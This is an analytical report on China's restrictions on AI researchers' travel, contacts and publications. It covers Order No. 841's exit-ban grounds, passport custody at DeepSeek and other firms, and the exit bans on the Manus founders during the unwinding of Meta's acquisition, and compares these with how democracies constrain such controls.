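# China's controls on AI researchers' travel, contacts and publications, and what democracies can do

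## The question, and how the cases are compared

Some governments limit where artificial intelligence (AI) researchers may travel, whom they may work with and what they may publish. These controls are less familiar than those on computer chips, which the United States has used against China since 2022. China is the main case. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad, and since 15 September 2026 State Council Order No. 841 has let ministries stop some citizens at the border to protect Chinese technology. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have also restricted researchers, publications or technology, under different laws and with different results.

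### Why chips are not enough

Progress in AI depends on computing power, data and algorithms (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Algorithms here are the methods developers use to train and run a model. Computing power is the easiest of these inputs to police because it comes from specialised chips and, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a small number of factories make virtually all the advanced ones. Algorithms are harder to police because they can be carried in a paper, a file or somebody's head.

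Finding a new method doesn't necessarily take much hardware either. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the computing power used in the original experiments behind 36 innovations in pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. Developers had used these innovations in two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A team limited to eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, could have developed about half of them. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's language models, came out of experiments on a single machine with eight older chips.

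That finding needs care because Barnett counted only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and many of the larger tests that show whether an idea still works in a big model. Many ideas don't, according to the practitioners Scher cites. The hardware behind new methods was also roughly doubling every year. Still, if ideas are easy to come up with but expensive to test at scale, then an engineer who has watched the big training runs knows results that would be expensive to reproduce.

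The problem gets worse over time for anyone relying on chips alone. Barnett collects estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years at the slowest of those rates, and less than one at the fastest. A finished model is a file, and the largest open ones are about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

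The people, meanwhile, are few. Scher puts the number who matter to frontier AI development in the thousands or tens of thousands, a small enough group for a ministry to keep a list. (Both authors add that controls on human researchers will lose much of their force if AI systems take over the research, a shift that is already under way.)

Knowledge of this sort leaves a country through three channels: travel, contacts and publication. An engineer can travel to join a foreign rival, or stay in Hangzhou and help a foreign team fix a failing training run by video call, which is a contact. Publication makes knowledge available to everyone at once, as the Transformer paper did. A company also publishes when it releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

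Chinese rule-makers seem to recognise that closing one channel leaves the others open. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that outbound investment rules in force since 1 July 2026 restrict both sending technical staff abroad and giving technical guidance across borders when the technology is one that China prohibits from export. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, advise companies in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* to ask whether a conversation, a remote login or a portable device might count as a transfer of controlled technology.

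### The claim, and three aims behind the controls

This report tests the claim that authoritarian states can enforce restrictions on people and knowledge to a degree that democracies cannot (an "enforcement advantage"). A stronger version of the claim adds that democracies could close the gap only by giving up their principles.

Whether a restriction works depends on what it is for, and discussions of AI talent often run three aims together.

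Export controls aim to keep technology from rivals. They let a person go anywhere as long as they don't take the controlled method with them. According to China Justice Observer's *Export Control Law of China (2020)* (2020), China's law covers technical data as well as goods, and it applies when a Chinese citizen supplies a controlled item to a foreigner as well as when the item crosses the border.

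Keeping talent at home is a different matter. Here a government fears losing a researcher's future work, regardless of what the researcher knows today, and money may prevent that loss as well as exit controls can. In his article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Alexander Yen mostly recommends more public research funding and better resources, but also cooling-off periods and repayment clauses for people whose training the public paid for.

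Another aim is to stop dangerous research, which succeeds only if nobody does the work, at home or abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with this aim. Its signatories would cap the scale of AI training and restrict research into algorithms that would bring superintelligence closer. Scher lists 28 ways to check that countries comply with such restrictions, including interviews with researchers and official review of papers before publication, and warns that bad actors could use some of them for political repression.

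These aims can conflict. A country that bars its best AI engineers from leaving keeps its talent and may keep its methods, but it doesn't slow the research, and may even speed it up if the engineers go back to work. Someone who wants the research stopped has a separate reason to care about borders. Barnett notes that a scheme for tracking researchers would break down if they moved to states that refused to cooperate. So proof that China can keep its engineers would not show that China, or anyone else, could halt a line of research.

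### Who decides in China, and what the courts can do

The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations such as Order No. 841, which rank below the laws of the National People's Congress, the legislature. It oversees the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy and runs the security review of foreign investment. It also oversees the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which is the main department enforcing export controls, according to National Law Review.

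The Cyberspace Administration regulates the internet and much of what AI companies do on it. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, citing Gizmodo, reported that in September 2026 the agency was investigating whether DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had passed users' queries to the American model Claude (*Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям*, 2026). The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and counter-intelligence. The legal scholar Lili Song explains in *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China* (2022) that national security organs are among the bodies that may seize a passport while a case is pending.

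The Communist Party ranks above all of these. It directs the government but is not legally part of it. It also has branches and committees (here called Party organisations) inside workplaces, including private firms.

Chinese citizens can sue government agencies. *The Rise of China's Judiciary and Its Limits*, from Stanford's China centre (SCCEI), summarises Yuxia Zhang and John Zhuang Liu's analysis of 1.64 million documents from such cases between 2014 and 2020. The number of cases that courts accepted rose by 79 per cent, and the share of first-instance cases that plaintiffs won rose from 33.2 to 42.2 per cent. Plaintiffs won 14.9 per cent of cases against police detention decisions by 2020, up from 9.6 per cent. They won 1.6 per cent of the rare cases about penalties for speech. Courts have no legal mandate to review the Party's own acts, and judges may not base a ruling on the constitution,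 which sets out the rights to speech and assembly.

Courts also may not hear suits over national defence, diplomacy or a regulation as such, according to China Justice Observer's summary of the rules on suing the government. A citizen might therefore be able to challenge a decision made under Order No. 841, but not the order itself. Even when a court hears a case, it may leave the underlying question undecided. In a case Song describes, Shanghai's exit authorities refused Zhao Qinjun a passport because the police had put him on an internal list of criminal suspects. He said that nobody had charged him or told him he was a suspect. The court upheld the refusal and held that whether he belonged on the list was a question for another proceeding.

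An engineer whom MOFCOM barred from leaving China could in theory challenge the ban in court, because it is an administrative decision. But the ban would also rest on a finding about national technological security, which seems likely to weigh more with the court.

### What binds a democracy

Democracies restrict people too, but within limits. The government has to act under a published law, so people can know in advance what it may do to them. It has to give reasons to the person affected, who can challenge the decision in a court independent of the officials who made it. The measure has to be proportionate, which in most legal systems means that it serves its stated purpose, no milder measure would work, and the harm to the individual is not excessive compared with the benefit. Some freedoms also weigh against a restriction from the start, above all the freedom to speak and publish and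 the freedom to leave a job or a country. Courts in the United States are especially hostile to prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before publication.

International law has a version of the test for leaving a country. As Song summarises it, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a state to restrict the right to leave only by law, only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals or the rights of others, and only in ways consistent with the covenant's other rights. China has signed the covenant but had not ratified it as of September 2022.

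It would be too neat to treat these limits as things that democracies have and China lacks. Order No. 841 is a published text, and it includes a duty to give reasons. Chinese courts know the idea of proportionality as well, although research described in Faculti's *State-Centric Proportionality Analysis in Chinese Administrative Litigation* (2024) suggests that they seldom use it and tend to put state or collective interests first. Democratic governments, for their part, sometimes break their own rules. The comparison has to look at practice on both sides, which means asking the same things of every case:

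1. Who decides, and under what law? An employer that holds on to a passport and a ministry that issues an exit ban may both keep someone at home, but, as Song and Guan stress, only the ministry's decision binds the border police.
2. Whom does the restriction cover? It might be one named person, everyone with a certain job, or everyone who knows a certain thing.
3. Does the person find out, and can he or she appeal to somebody with the power to overturn the decision?
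4. What happened? Officials may hold a power for years without using it, or act for years without a clear power.
5. What evidence is there of an effect? That an engineer stayed home is one finding. That the technology stayed home, or that a rival fell behind, is another and much harder to establish.

### How far to trust the evidence

Most of the public evidence for the newest Chinese measures comes from unnamed sources. Bloomberg Law attributes its account to "people familiar with the matter" who asked for anonymity because the subject is sensitive. From an established news organisation, that is decent evidence that some officials have told some people to ask permission. It is much weaker evidence of how many people must ask, under what legal authority, and how often officials refuse. InternetUA and the Australian Institute of International Affairs both base their accounts of the travel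 curbs on Bloomberg's reporting, so they don't add independent evidence. A report from a second outlet with its own informants would add some, and a document or a named researcher would add more.

Legal texts show exactly who may do what to whom, which anonymous reports do poorly, but they don't show whether anyone does it. A 1987 Chinese notice requires officials to tell people about an exit ban as early as possible, and not at the border. Song found that in practice most people learned of the ban when border officers stopped them, including thousands of people at one Shanghai airport. The campaign group Safeguard Defenders reports the same pattern from interviews with people under such bans, though it works mainly on human rights cases and may not see other kinds.

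Order No. 841 now requires officials to give written reasons and explain how to seek redress. Article 6, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), also makes an exception for cases where notice could affect national security, and the wording doesn't indicate how often officials will use it. The Japanese company Timewell (2026) reported in a column that, as of 6 November 2026, it had found no implementing rules and no reported use of the new technology ban.

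Commentary on a legal text reflects the commentator's slant. Song and Guan, who write for the firm's clients, say the rules are not meant to tighten controls on people's movement. An AFP report, published in The New Indian Express as *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), calls the same nineteen articles "sweeping travel restrictions".

Statistical studies can show patterns that no single case reveals, but only among recorded cases. Zhang and Liu used judgments that Chinese courts had put online. The data omit people who never dared to sue, and Zhang and Liu suspect that courts turned away many of the suits that touched on Party decisions. The 42 per cent win rate therefore covers only disputes that courts agreed to hear, many of them about land, and does not measure an AI engineer's chance of overturning an exit ban.

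No such statistics exist for most restrictions on researchers, in China or elsewhere. Judgements about a rule's effect then rest on comparing what happened before and after it came in, but people may stay, leave or stop publishing for unrelated reasons.

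## Travel approval for AI staff at private firms, and the 2026 exit rules

The controls on AI staff at private firms grew out of much older controls on people who work for the state. For years the government has restricted travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned companies, according to Bloomberg's May 2026 report, which ThePrint republished in full as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026). State-owned companies also commonly hold the passports of their senior executives and Party officials (passport custody). The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) writes in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* that in some cases the older restrictions also covered the person's family.

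China's Law on Guarding State Secrets gives some of these controls a clear legal basis. It requires people whose posts give them access to state secrets to get approval before going abroad, and a company that does classified work can have such posts. The law may explain the restrictions at a well-known mainland AI chip company. An executive there told the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao that staff with access to secrets, the executive included, came under exit restrictions several years ago and need strict approval even for Hong Kong (星島日報, *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批*, 2026). Since 2025, officials appear to have also started choosing people for their skill in AI, not only for their formal access to secrets.

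### Advice and passports in 2025

On 28 February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to Reuters' summary of the story (Timsina 2025), officials discouraged executives in AI, robotics and other sensitive industries from visiting the US or its allies unless a trip was absolutely necessary. Those who still went had to report their plans beforehand and, after returning, brief the authorities on what they had done and whom they had met.

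Officials reportedly worried that travellers might give away confidential information about China's progress, or that a foreign government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at Washington's request during the first Trump administration. The fear of detention makes the advice look a little like the travel warnings that many governments issue, but the briefing on return does nothing to keep a traveller safe.

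GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* describes warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the eastern province where DeepSeek's parent company is based, but no official ban. Timsina wrote that the founder of one major AI start-up cancelled a US trip in 2024 after instructions from Beijing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, but the account does not link his decision to an instruction.

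DeepSeek, which had become famous for its R1 model in January 2025, went further within weeks. The US technology news site The Information reported, citing three people familiar with the company, that DeepSeek's executives had forbidden some research and development staff to travel abroad freely. Other outlets added that these staff had to hand in their passports.

The passport custody had begun by March 2025, when The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* described it and referred to the Paris summit as an event of the previous month. Later articles suggest later dates, by as much as a year. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, published in May 2026, places the start "earlier this year", in March, shortly after R1. It seems to have the right month but the wrong year. The Cryptonomist (2026) mentions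 a Bloomberg report from December 2025 about curbs on some DeepSeek executives. That report, if it exists, could concern a later extension to executives, but Bloomberg's own account of the background in May 2026 doesn't mention it.

The date of the order is clearer than who gave it. The Information attributed the travel restriction to company executives. The Asia Business Daily reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, took the passports, and it described this as part of new Chinese government controls. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* left the question open. It also put DeepSeek's workforce at about 130. The number of DeepSeek staff affected at the time was probably lower, because the reports concern only people working on the models.

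Two other people told The Information that Zhejiang's provincial government had also begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person. A year later, in late April 2026, the NDRC and other agencies told leading AI firms, including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, to refuse American capital in coming funding rounds unless they had clearance, according to The Next Web. These measures deal with investors and company leaders. They would not detect an engineer discussing work with a foreign colleague over dinner in Shanghai, though the briefing after a trip abroad might.

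### The approval list in 2026

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had started to require travel approval from some AI professionals at private firms. According to Bloomberg's sources, some private-sector engineers had already had to report their travel plans for some time, but they did not always need permission. Those who only had to report a trip could still go if an official objected.

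The people officials had notified were founders, researchers and executives. Agencies were adding names based more on how important they judged each person to be to the country than on seniority or employer. A rule for state executives applies to whoever holds the job, so people can anticipate it and end the restriction by changing jobs. An engineer on the AI list has no published criteria to check and may still be restricted after moving to another employer.

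Bloomberg's sources referred to "relevant authorities" without naming them, so it isn't clear whether a ministry, a provincial government or a security agency approves the trips. Bloomberg also didn't know how widely the curbs would apply, how senior a person had to be to need approval, or which roles officials might add. The text in ThePrint gives no figures for applications or refusals and mentions no penalty for travelling without permission. The Standard's *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

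Some retellings added details missing from Bloomberg's May report. The Next Web cited Bloomberg for the claim that researchers at a wider group of private firms were now surrendering their passports. Bloomberg's text mentions passport custody only at state-owned enterprises, and describes private-sector staff as needing approval to travel. Private firms other than DeepSeek may well have begun holding passports, but the May report is not evidence of it.

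Beijing has said very little about the reported controls. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not answer Bloomberg's faxed request for comment, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek responded. The State Council's information office did not immediately answer Reuters about the 2025 travel advice. Silence from a Chinese ministry is normal and doesn't confirm the story, but it leaves the people on the list without any official text to point to.

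On 28 September 2026, two weeks after Order No. 841 took effect, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies now also needed Beijing's permission to travel abroad, even for a short trip. Officials consider these executives' work critical to state security. Two people said that government departments had already told several specialists to get approval for their relatives' travel, and that the authorities planned to lengthen the list over time. InternetUA translated long passages of the article.

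吳 adds that this was not a total ban and that nobody could say whether one standard applied to all the families. Evidence from 星島日報 suggests that it did not. The chip executive who needed approval to travel to Hong Kong said that spouses and children at the company had so far faced no restrictions, and that the children could still apply to study abroad. This account comes from one person at one firm, but it is one of the few pieces of evidence that do not come from Bloomberg's informants, and it is consistent with officials deciding case by case.

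The stated reason for including relatives' travel, even a spouse's holiday, is that relatives could carry information out. 吳 reports speculation that the aim is to stop whole families from leaving for good. This seems a more plausible motive than controlling leaks alone, because a child on a school trip is unlikely to carry out training methods, while an engineer whose partner and children are at home has a strong reason to come back from a conference.

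### What Order No. 841 adds

The State Council published Order No. 841 on 31 July 2026, between Bloomberg's two reports. The order's text doesn't support 吳's description of it as providing a legal basis for the approval list.

At a press briefing, officials from the justice and public security ministries and the immigration agency presented the order mainly as a way to fill gaps in three areas. These were the safety of Chinese citizens abroad, the entry of foreigners, and the agencies that help people with visas and passports (Song and Guan summarise the briefing in their commentary for Han Kun). Technology was not among them. It appears in one sentence of Article 4, which sets out three grounds for an exit ban on a Chinese citizen:

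| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud, or for crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province after diplomats or others have verified the facts | Six months to three years from the return to China |
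| Breach of export control, technology trade or similar rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | MOFCOM or another State Council department | None given |

In Sinocism's translation, the technology ground requires that the person has broken a rule and that the breach may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Both conditions give officials considerable discretion, because the list of rules ends with "or other regulations" and the danger need only be possible. The ground for border offences applies only if the person has already served a detention penalty. Article 4 mentions no earlier penalty or conviction for the technology ground, so a ministry could apparently find the breach and impose the ban in the same decision.

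The exit ban also has no stated time limit for an engineer who sent controlled source code to a colleague in Singapore, whereas someone who crossed the border illegally knows that theirs will end within three years. Song and Guan say that the provision "does not prescribe a uniform fixed term", which could describe a ministry that sets an end date in each decision or one that never does. Some technical knowledge goes stale in months and some stays valuable for decades, which is a reason for flexible terms but also for regular review, and Article 4 doesn't provide for any. AI moves so fast that even a two-year ban could leave a researcher without most of what a foreign employer would want to hire them for.

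The order builds on a broader power in the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since July 2013. Article 12 lists the circumstances in which a Chinese citizen may not leave the country. Most are fairly specific, such as an unfinished criminal sentence or a court's decision in a pending civil case, but Article 12(5) covers anyone who may endanger national security and interests, if a competent department of the State Council decides that they may not leave.

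Article 12(5) doesn't require the person to have broken any rule. So on paper, the 2026 technology ground is narrower than the power ministries have held since 2013, and a ministry that wanted to stop an engineer with a clean record could try to use the older power. The authorities evidently didn't need the new order to act in a technology case. In March 2026 they told two co-founders of the AI start-up Manus that they could not leave China, according to the Financial Times story summarised in Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

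The new wording still matters because it publicly links export control to restrictions on leaving the country, and that warning can change behaviour even if no one is banned from leaving. Under the 2013 law, an engineer might not have guessed that a careless file transfer could threaten "national security and interests". The order now names the type of rule and the ministry. Dylan Loh, a political scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told AFP that the restrictions "send a message" about leaks in sensitive areas, The New Indian Express reported.

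Article 6 requires written reasons for anyone "lawfully denied permission to leave", so the requirement should also apply to bans under Article 12(5). This is an improvement, since some travellers have, according to some accounts, learned of their bans from a border officer.

The protection that notice offers is limited. Song and Guan take the article to require written notice before the restriction begins, but the text sets no deadline for telling the person. The national security exception also extends to criminal investigations and "similar matters". A ban to protect technological security will often involve national security, so the exception could remove the right to notice in the cases that concern AI engineers. The immigration officer at the airport can't supply the missing information, because Article 6 has officers pass on only what the deciding authority put in its notice.

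Article 3 has had less attention, but it may affect more travellers. It requires the reasons people give for a trip to be true, and lets immigration officials ask for documents and electronic data to check them. If an engineer says a trip is a holiday and the officer finds a job interview in the engineer's calendar, the officer can refuse exit for the false statement alone, without proof that any technology was about to leave the country. Song and Guan count the checking of electronic data among the order's most substantive changes, though they discuss it mainly as a way to catch people who use two nationalities.

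Timewell found no reported case of a ministry using the technology ground, but it was writing less than eight weeks after the order took effect, and under the secrecy exception the person concerned might not have an explanation to publish. Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn how China applies the order only once there were cases. He also pointed to Min Zin, an American political analyst whom China took into custody in June, as a sign of how many people the authorities might stop. But Min Zin is a foreigner suspected of a crime, and Article 4 concerns Chinese citizens, so his case is weak evidence of how the authorities will treat engineers.

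There are no reliable numbers for the approval list either. Bloomberg's sources said the families of "several" specialists were restricted but gave no total for the list. The Next Web's figure of "several thousand researchers" is an unsourced estimate of how many might eventually be affected. This evidence doesn't support any figure for the number of AI staff under travel controls in China.

### Travel approval without an approval law

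Song and Guan conclude that Order No. 841 creates no new system of exit approval, and that officials may not keep someone in China solely because of their occupation or employer. Bloomberg describes officials requiring people chosen for their importance to AI to get approval before they travel. Both accounts can be right, because officials can keep someone in China without an exit ban.

An employer can stop an employee from leaving the country by holding their passport, even though its decision does not bind the border police. It can do this without a breach of export rules or a finding about national security. Article 6 does not require it to give reasons either, because that duty falls on the authority that decides an exit ban.

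Officials can tell a company or a founder what they expect without issuing a formal order. AI firms depend on the goodwill of the agencies that clear their funding and stock market listings, so a request can work nearly as well as an order. The Next Web writes that companies sometimes present passport custody as their own policy and sometimes as government guidance, and that the difference is blurred in practice. This ambiguity is useful to officials because no agency has signed anything that ties it to the arrangement if it causes trouble.

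Companies also have their own reasons to control staff travel. They don't want to lose their best people to a rival, and since September they have had to worry about the technology ground too. Song and Guan advise firms to include business travel in their export control procedures, with different checks before departure for core technical staff and for people on routine trips. They also recommend an advance review when an employee plans to join a foreign competitor. A firm that follows this sensible legal advice ends up with a travel approval system that sorts people by their work, even if no official has asked for one.

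The reported requirement has an even weaker legal basis when it is applied to families. A spouse who has never handled controlled technology can't have breached the rules that the technology ground refers to. Unless a ministry claims under Article 12(5) that the spouse might endanger national security, the requirement depends on the engineer's willingness to comply. Engineers may be quite willing when the same officials decide on their own next trip.

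These informal methods are weak against employees who quit. Someone who resigns and recovers their passport has left the employer's system, and an official's unwritten request is not enough to stop anyone at passport control. It is unclear whether border officers can see the approval list. If they cannot, the authorities need a formal exit ban to stop people determined to leave, which the 2013 law and the 2026 order provide. Holding passports and giving unwritten instructions can then control the large majority, who would rather keep their jobs.

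The Next Web argues that the controls will become harder to enforce as they spread from a few DeepSeek staff to thousands of researchers. That is true of any system in which an official reviews each trip, but less so of passport custody, because employers do the work and holding one more passport takes them little extra effort.

### An engineer with an invitation

Suppose an engineer named Lin, who trains language models at a private company in Hangzhou, is invited to speak at a conference in Canada.

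She first asks her manager. If the company follows advice like Song and Guan's, someone will ask what she will present, who will attend, which laptop she will take, and whether export controls cover any of the content. The company may refuse at this stage for business reasons, and she may never find out whether an official had a view.

Lin can go if she is not on the approval list and her company agrees. If officials have told her that she is on the list, her request goes to the "relevant authorities", most likely through her employer. If they approve it, the company would hand over her passport for the trip. At the airport, an immigration officer may ask why she is travelling and look at supporting documents or data. When she returns, officials may ask whom she met, if they still follow their 2025 practice. Song and Guan point out that an organisation's consent does not prevent another authority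 from imposing an exit ban.

If the answer is no, Lin will probably hear it from her manager, perhaps in a single sentence, and the company will keep her passport. To challenge the refusal in court, she would need to show that a government agency made an administrative decision, and she has nothing in writing to prove it. She could instead sue her employer under China's Passport Law, which forbids anyone to withhold a passport unlawfully, but the company could answer that she handed hers over under a policy she had accepted. Even if she won, she would have sued her employer and annoyed the officials behind the refusal over one conference.

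Her position is different if MOFCOM has issued a formal ban. Say that last year she sent a foreign co-author some export-controlled training code. MOFCOM can find that she broke the export rules and that the breach may endanger technological security. It then notifies the immigration authorities. It also writes to her with its reasons and the ways to seek redress, unless it invokes the national security exception, in which case she may first learn of the ban at passport control.

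With a letter, Lin can contest the decision. She can ask for administrative reconsideration, a review within the government, but a ministry reviews its own decisions. She can then go to court, where she would want to argue that the code was never on the export catalogue, or that it was harmless by the time she sent it. The judges might decline to examine those claims, much as the Shanghai court declined to ask whether Zhao Qinjun belonged on the police's list of suspects. The conference would be long over by the time anyone ruled. She would still have reason to continue, because Article 4 sets no end date and the ban could otherwise keep her from every later conference.

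Formal law therefore gives Lin more procedural protection when the state accuses her of something than when it doesn't. A ban for a breach comes with a named ministry, a stated ground and, in principle, a letter. Bloomberg's informants describe trips being refused to engineers who have done nothing wrong, and those refusals may come with no document.

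## Manus: exit bans and the reversal of a sale to Meta

Six months before Order No. 841 took effect, China reportedly imposed exit bans on Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, two founders of the company that makes Manus, an AI agent that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The company had moved from Beijing to Singapore in 2025 and then sold itself to Meta. By October 2026, Meta had sold it back to earlier investors, most of them Chinese, and both founders could reportedly travel again.

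### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

The Beijing firm Butterfly Effect, founded in 2022, launched Manus in March 2025. The product quickly became popular in China and Silicon Valley, and the American venture capital firm Benchmark invested. In July the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and took its team out of China, according to *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) in Lianhe Zaobao, a Chinese-language newspaper in Singapore.

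American rules gave the company reasons to leave China. Gordon (2026) points out in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that the United States largely bars investment in Chinese AI, and that the US Treasury was reportedly looking into Benchmark's investment. A Singaporean company might also have found it easier to buy advanced Nvidia chips.

Other Chinese companies had tried the same move with little success. TikTok put its international headquarters in Singapore while it fought a US ban, but it still had to deal with the ban. The fashion retailer Shein became a Singaporean company before a planned listing in New York, but by April 2026 it had not listed anywhere.

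Manus announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta in a deal worth about $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owner would keep a stake and that Manus would end its services and operations in China, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The sale closed before the end of the month, according to *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026) by the law firm O'Melveny & Myers.

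### The summons to Beijing

On 8 January 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said it would assess whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology trade and outbound investment, the Chinese business news outlet Caixin reported in *China to Review Meta's Acquisition of AI Startup Manus* (2026). According to Gordon, Chinese authorities pointed out that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology.

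In March the NDRC called Xiao, the chief executive, and Ji, the chief scientist, to a meeting in Beijing. Both were based in Singapore. Officials asked them about possible breaches of the rules on foreign direct investment and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times story summarised by Bloomberg Government. The Manila Times' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026) reports that they could still travel within the country and that Manus began looking for law firms and consultancies to help.

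A foreign ministry spokesperson said the next day that he was unaware of the matter (Caixin, *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban*, 2026). Even so, the evidence is better for these exit bans than for the approval list, because the reports name the two founders and more than one news organisation seems to have had its own sources. Reuters cited people familiar with the situation, according to Quartz (2026). The Wall Street Journal, in a story listed by The Wire China, also reported that Beijing was weighing penalties for key figures at Manus.

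These accounts do not identify the legal provision behind the bans. The national security ground in Article 12(5) of the 2013 exit law would have been broad enough to cover them. The founders learned of the bans at a meeting rather than at passport control.

### An order without reasons

On 27 April the NDRC announced that its office for the security review of foreign investment had prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it. The one-sentence announcement cited "laws and regulations" without specifying any, gave no reasons and did not name Meta. The version published by the state news agency Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), refers to the "Manus acquisition project", so it is unclear which company or assets the NDRC claimed the power to review.

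That question matters because the sale appeared to take place outside China. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* points out that the buyer was incorporated in Delaware and that the company publicly presented as the seller was Singaporean. The NDRC presumably relied on the older Beijing companies that Manus grew out of, but it didn't say so.

The legal grounds also changed. In January MOFCOM had pointed to rules on technology and investment leaving China, but the NDRC acted under 2021 measures for reviewing foreign investment. Its announcement therefore doesn't show whether officials found that Manus had exported controlled technology, or even whether they finished investigating.

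*The Manus Decision* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls the decision the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, more cautiously calls it "likely" the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector. Without an earlier public case or stated reasons, other companies planning a sale could learn very little about which deals would be blocked.

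Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, tried to reassure such companies. The full title of its commentary *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition* adds that the order does not prohibit AI companies from going abroad. The commentary also relays the view that selling all of Manus to foreign investors carried significant risk. It offers a clue to official thinking but is not a legal explanation from the NDRC.

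Meta said that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry". It repeated this after the order, but began to separate from Manus.

### How Meta gave Manus up

By late April, Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team, and investors such as Tencent and HongShan had received their share of the sale price. Gordon wrote at the time that it wasn't clear how anyone could unwind the deal.

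Meta began unwinding the deal at the beginning of June by barring Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data and stopping its own employees from using Manus for internal projects, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. Meta told employees in a memo to move existing work to its own systems because it was "sunsetting" the product. By then, Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back.

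Former shareholders including Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan bought Manus back from Meta for $2 billion, the price Meta had paid, as reported in Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again and would delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December, the day the sale was announced (AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026)). It resumed independent operation on 1 September, led by Xiao, Ji and a third founder, Zhang Tao. According to Caixin, Singapore's position was that it respected each country's security concerns and that the affair had not broken Singaporean law.

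The exit bans lasted longer than the investigation that reportedly led to them. In mid-August the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift them after the sale was reversed, and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. Regulators led by the NDRC still had to give the reversal plan final approval, according to *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), from Portugal's public broadcaster RTP.

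On 8 October Lianhe Zaobao reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that officials had lifted the restrictions on both founders. It did not say when, but it also reported that Xiao was in Singapore on 28 September for the launch of a new version of Manus. His ban must have ended by then, unless officials had let him out for that trip alone. The unnamed source is the only evidence that Ji's ban was lifted.

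### Did the exit bans cause the reversal?

China could stop Xiao and Ji at its border once they had come to Beijing, although it could not send inspectors into an office in Singapore or seize a company that Meta owned. Moving the company had put its headquarters and most of its staff outside China's reach, but the founders gave up that protection when they answered the summons. The reports don't explain why they went. The founders may have expected a normal regulatory meeting, or thought that refusing would endanger people and business interests they still had in China.

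The timing suggests that officials used the bans as pressure. If they had only wanted to question the founders, they could have let them leave after the decision on 27 April. Instead the bans were still in force in mid-August, and the reported plan to end them followed the agreement to separate from Meta. In the same weeks, regulators told Manus that its operations would be unaffected once the separation was complete, according to *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報.

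But officials could have kept the founders in China for more ordinary reasons. Gordon notes that Beijing routinely stops people from leaving when they may face investigation. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that officials were considering penalties. If they still were after the order, they had a reason to keep Xiao and Ji from leaving. They may also have wanted the founders nearby to arrange the separation, which the NDRC had yet to approve.

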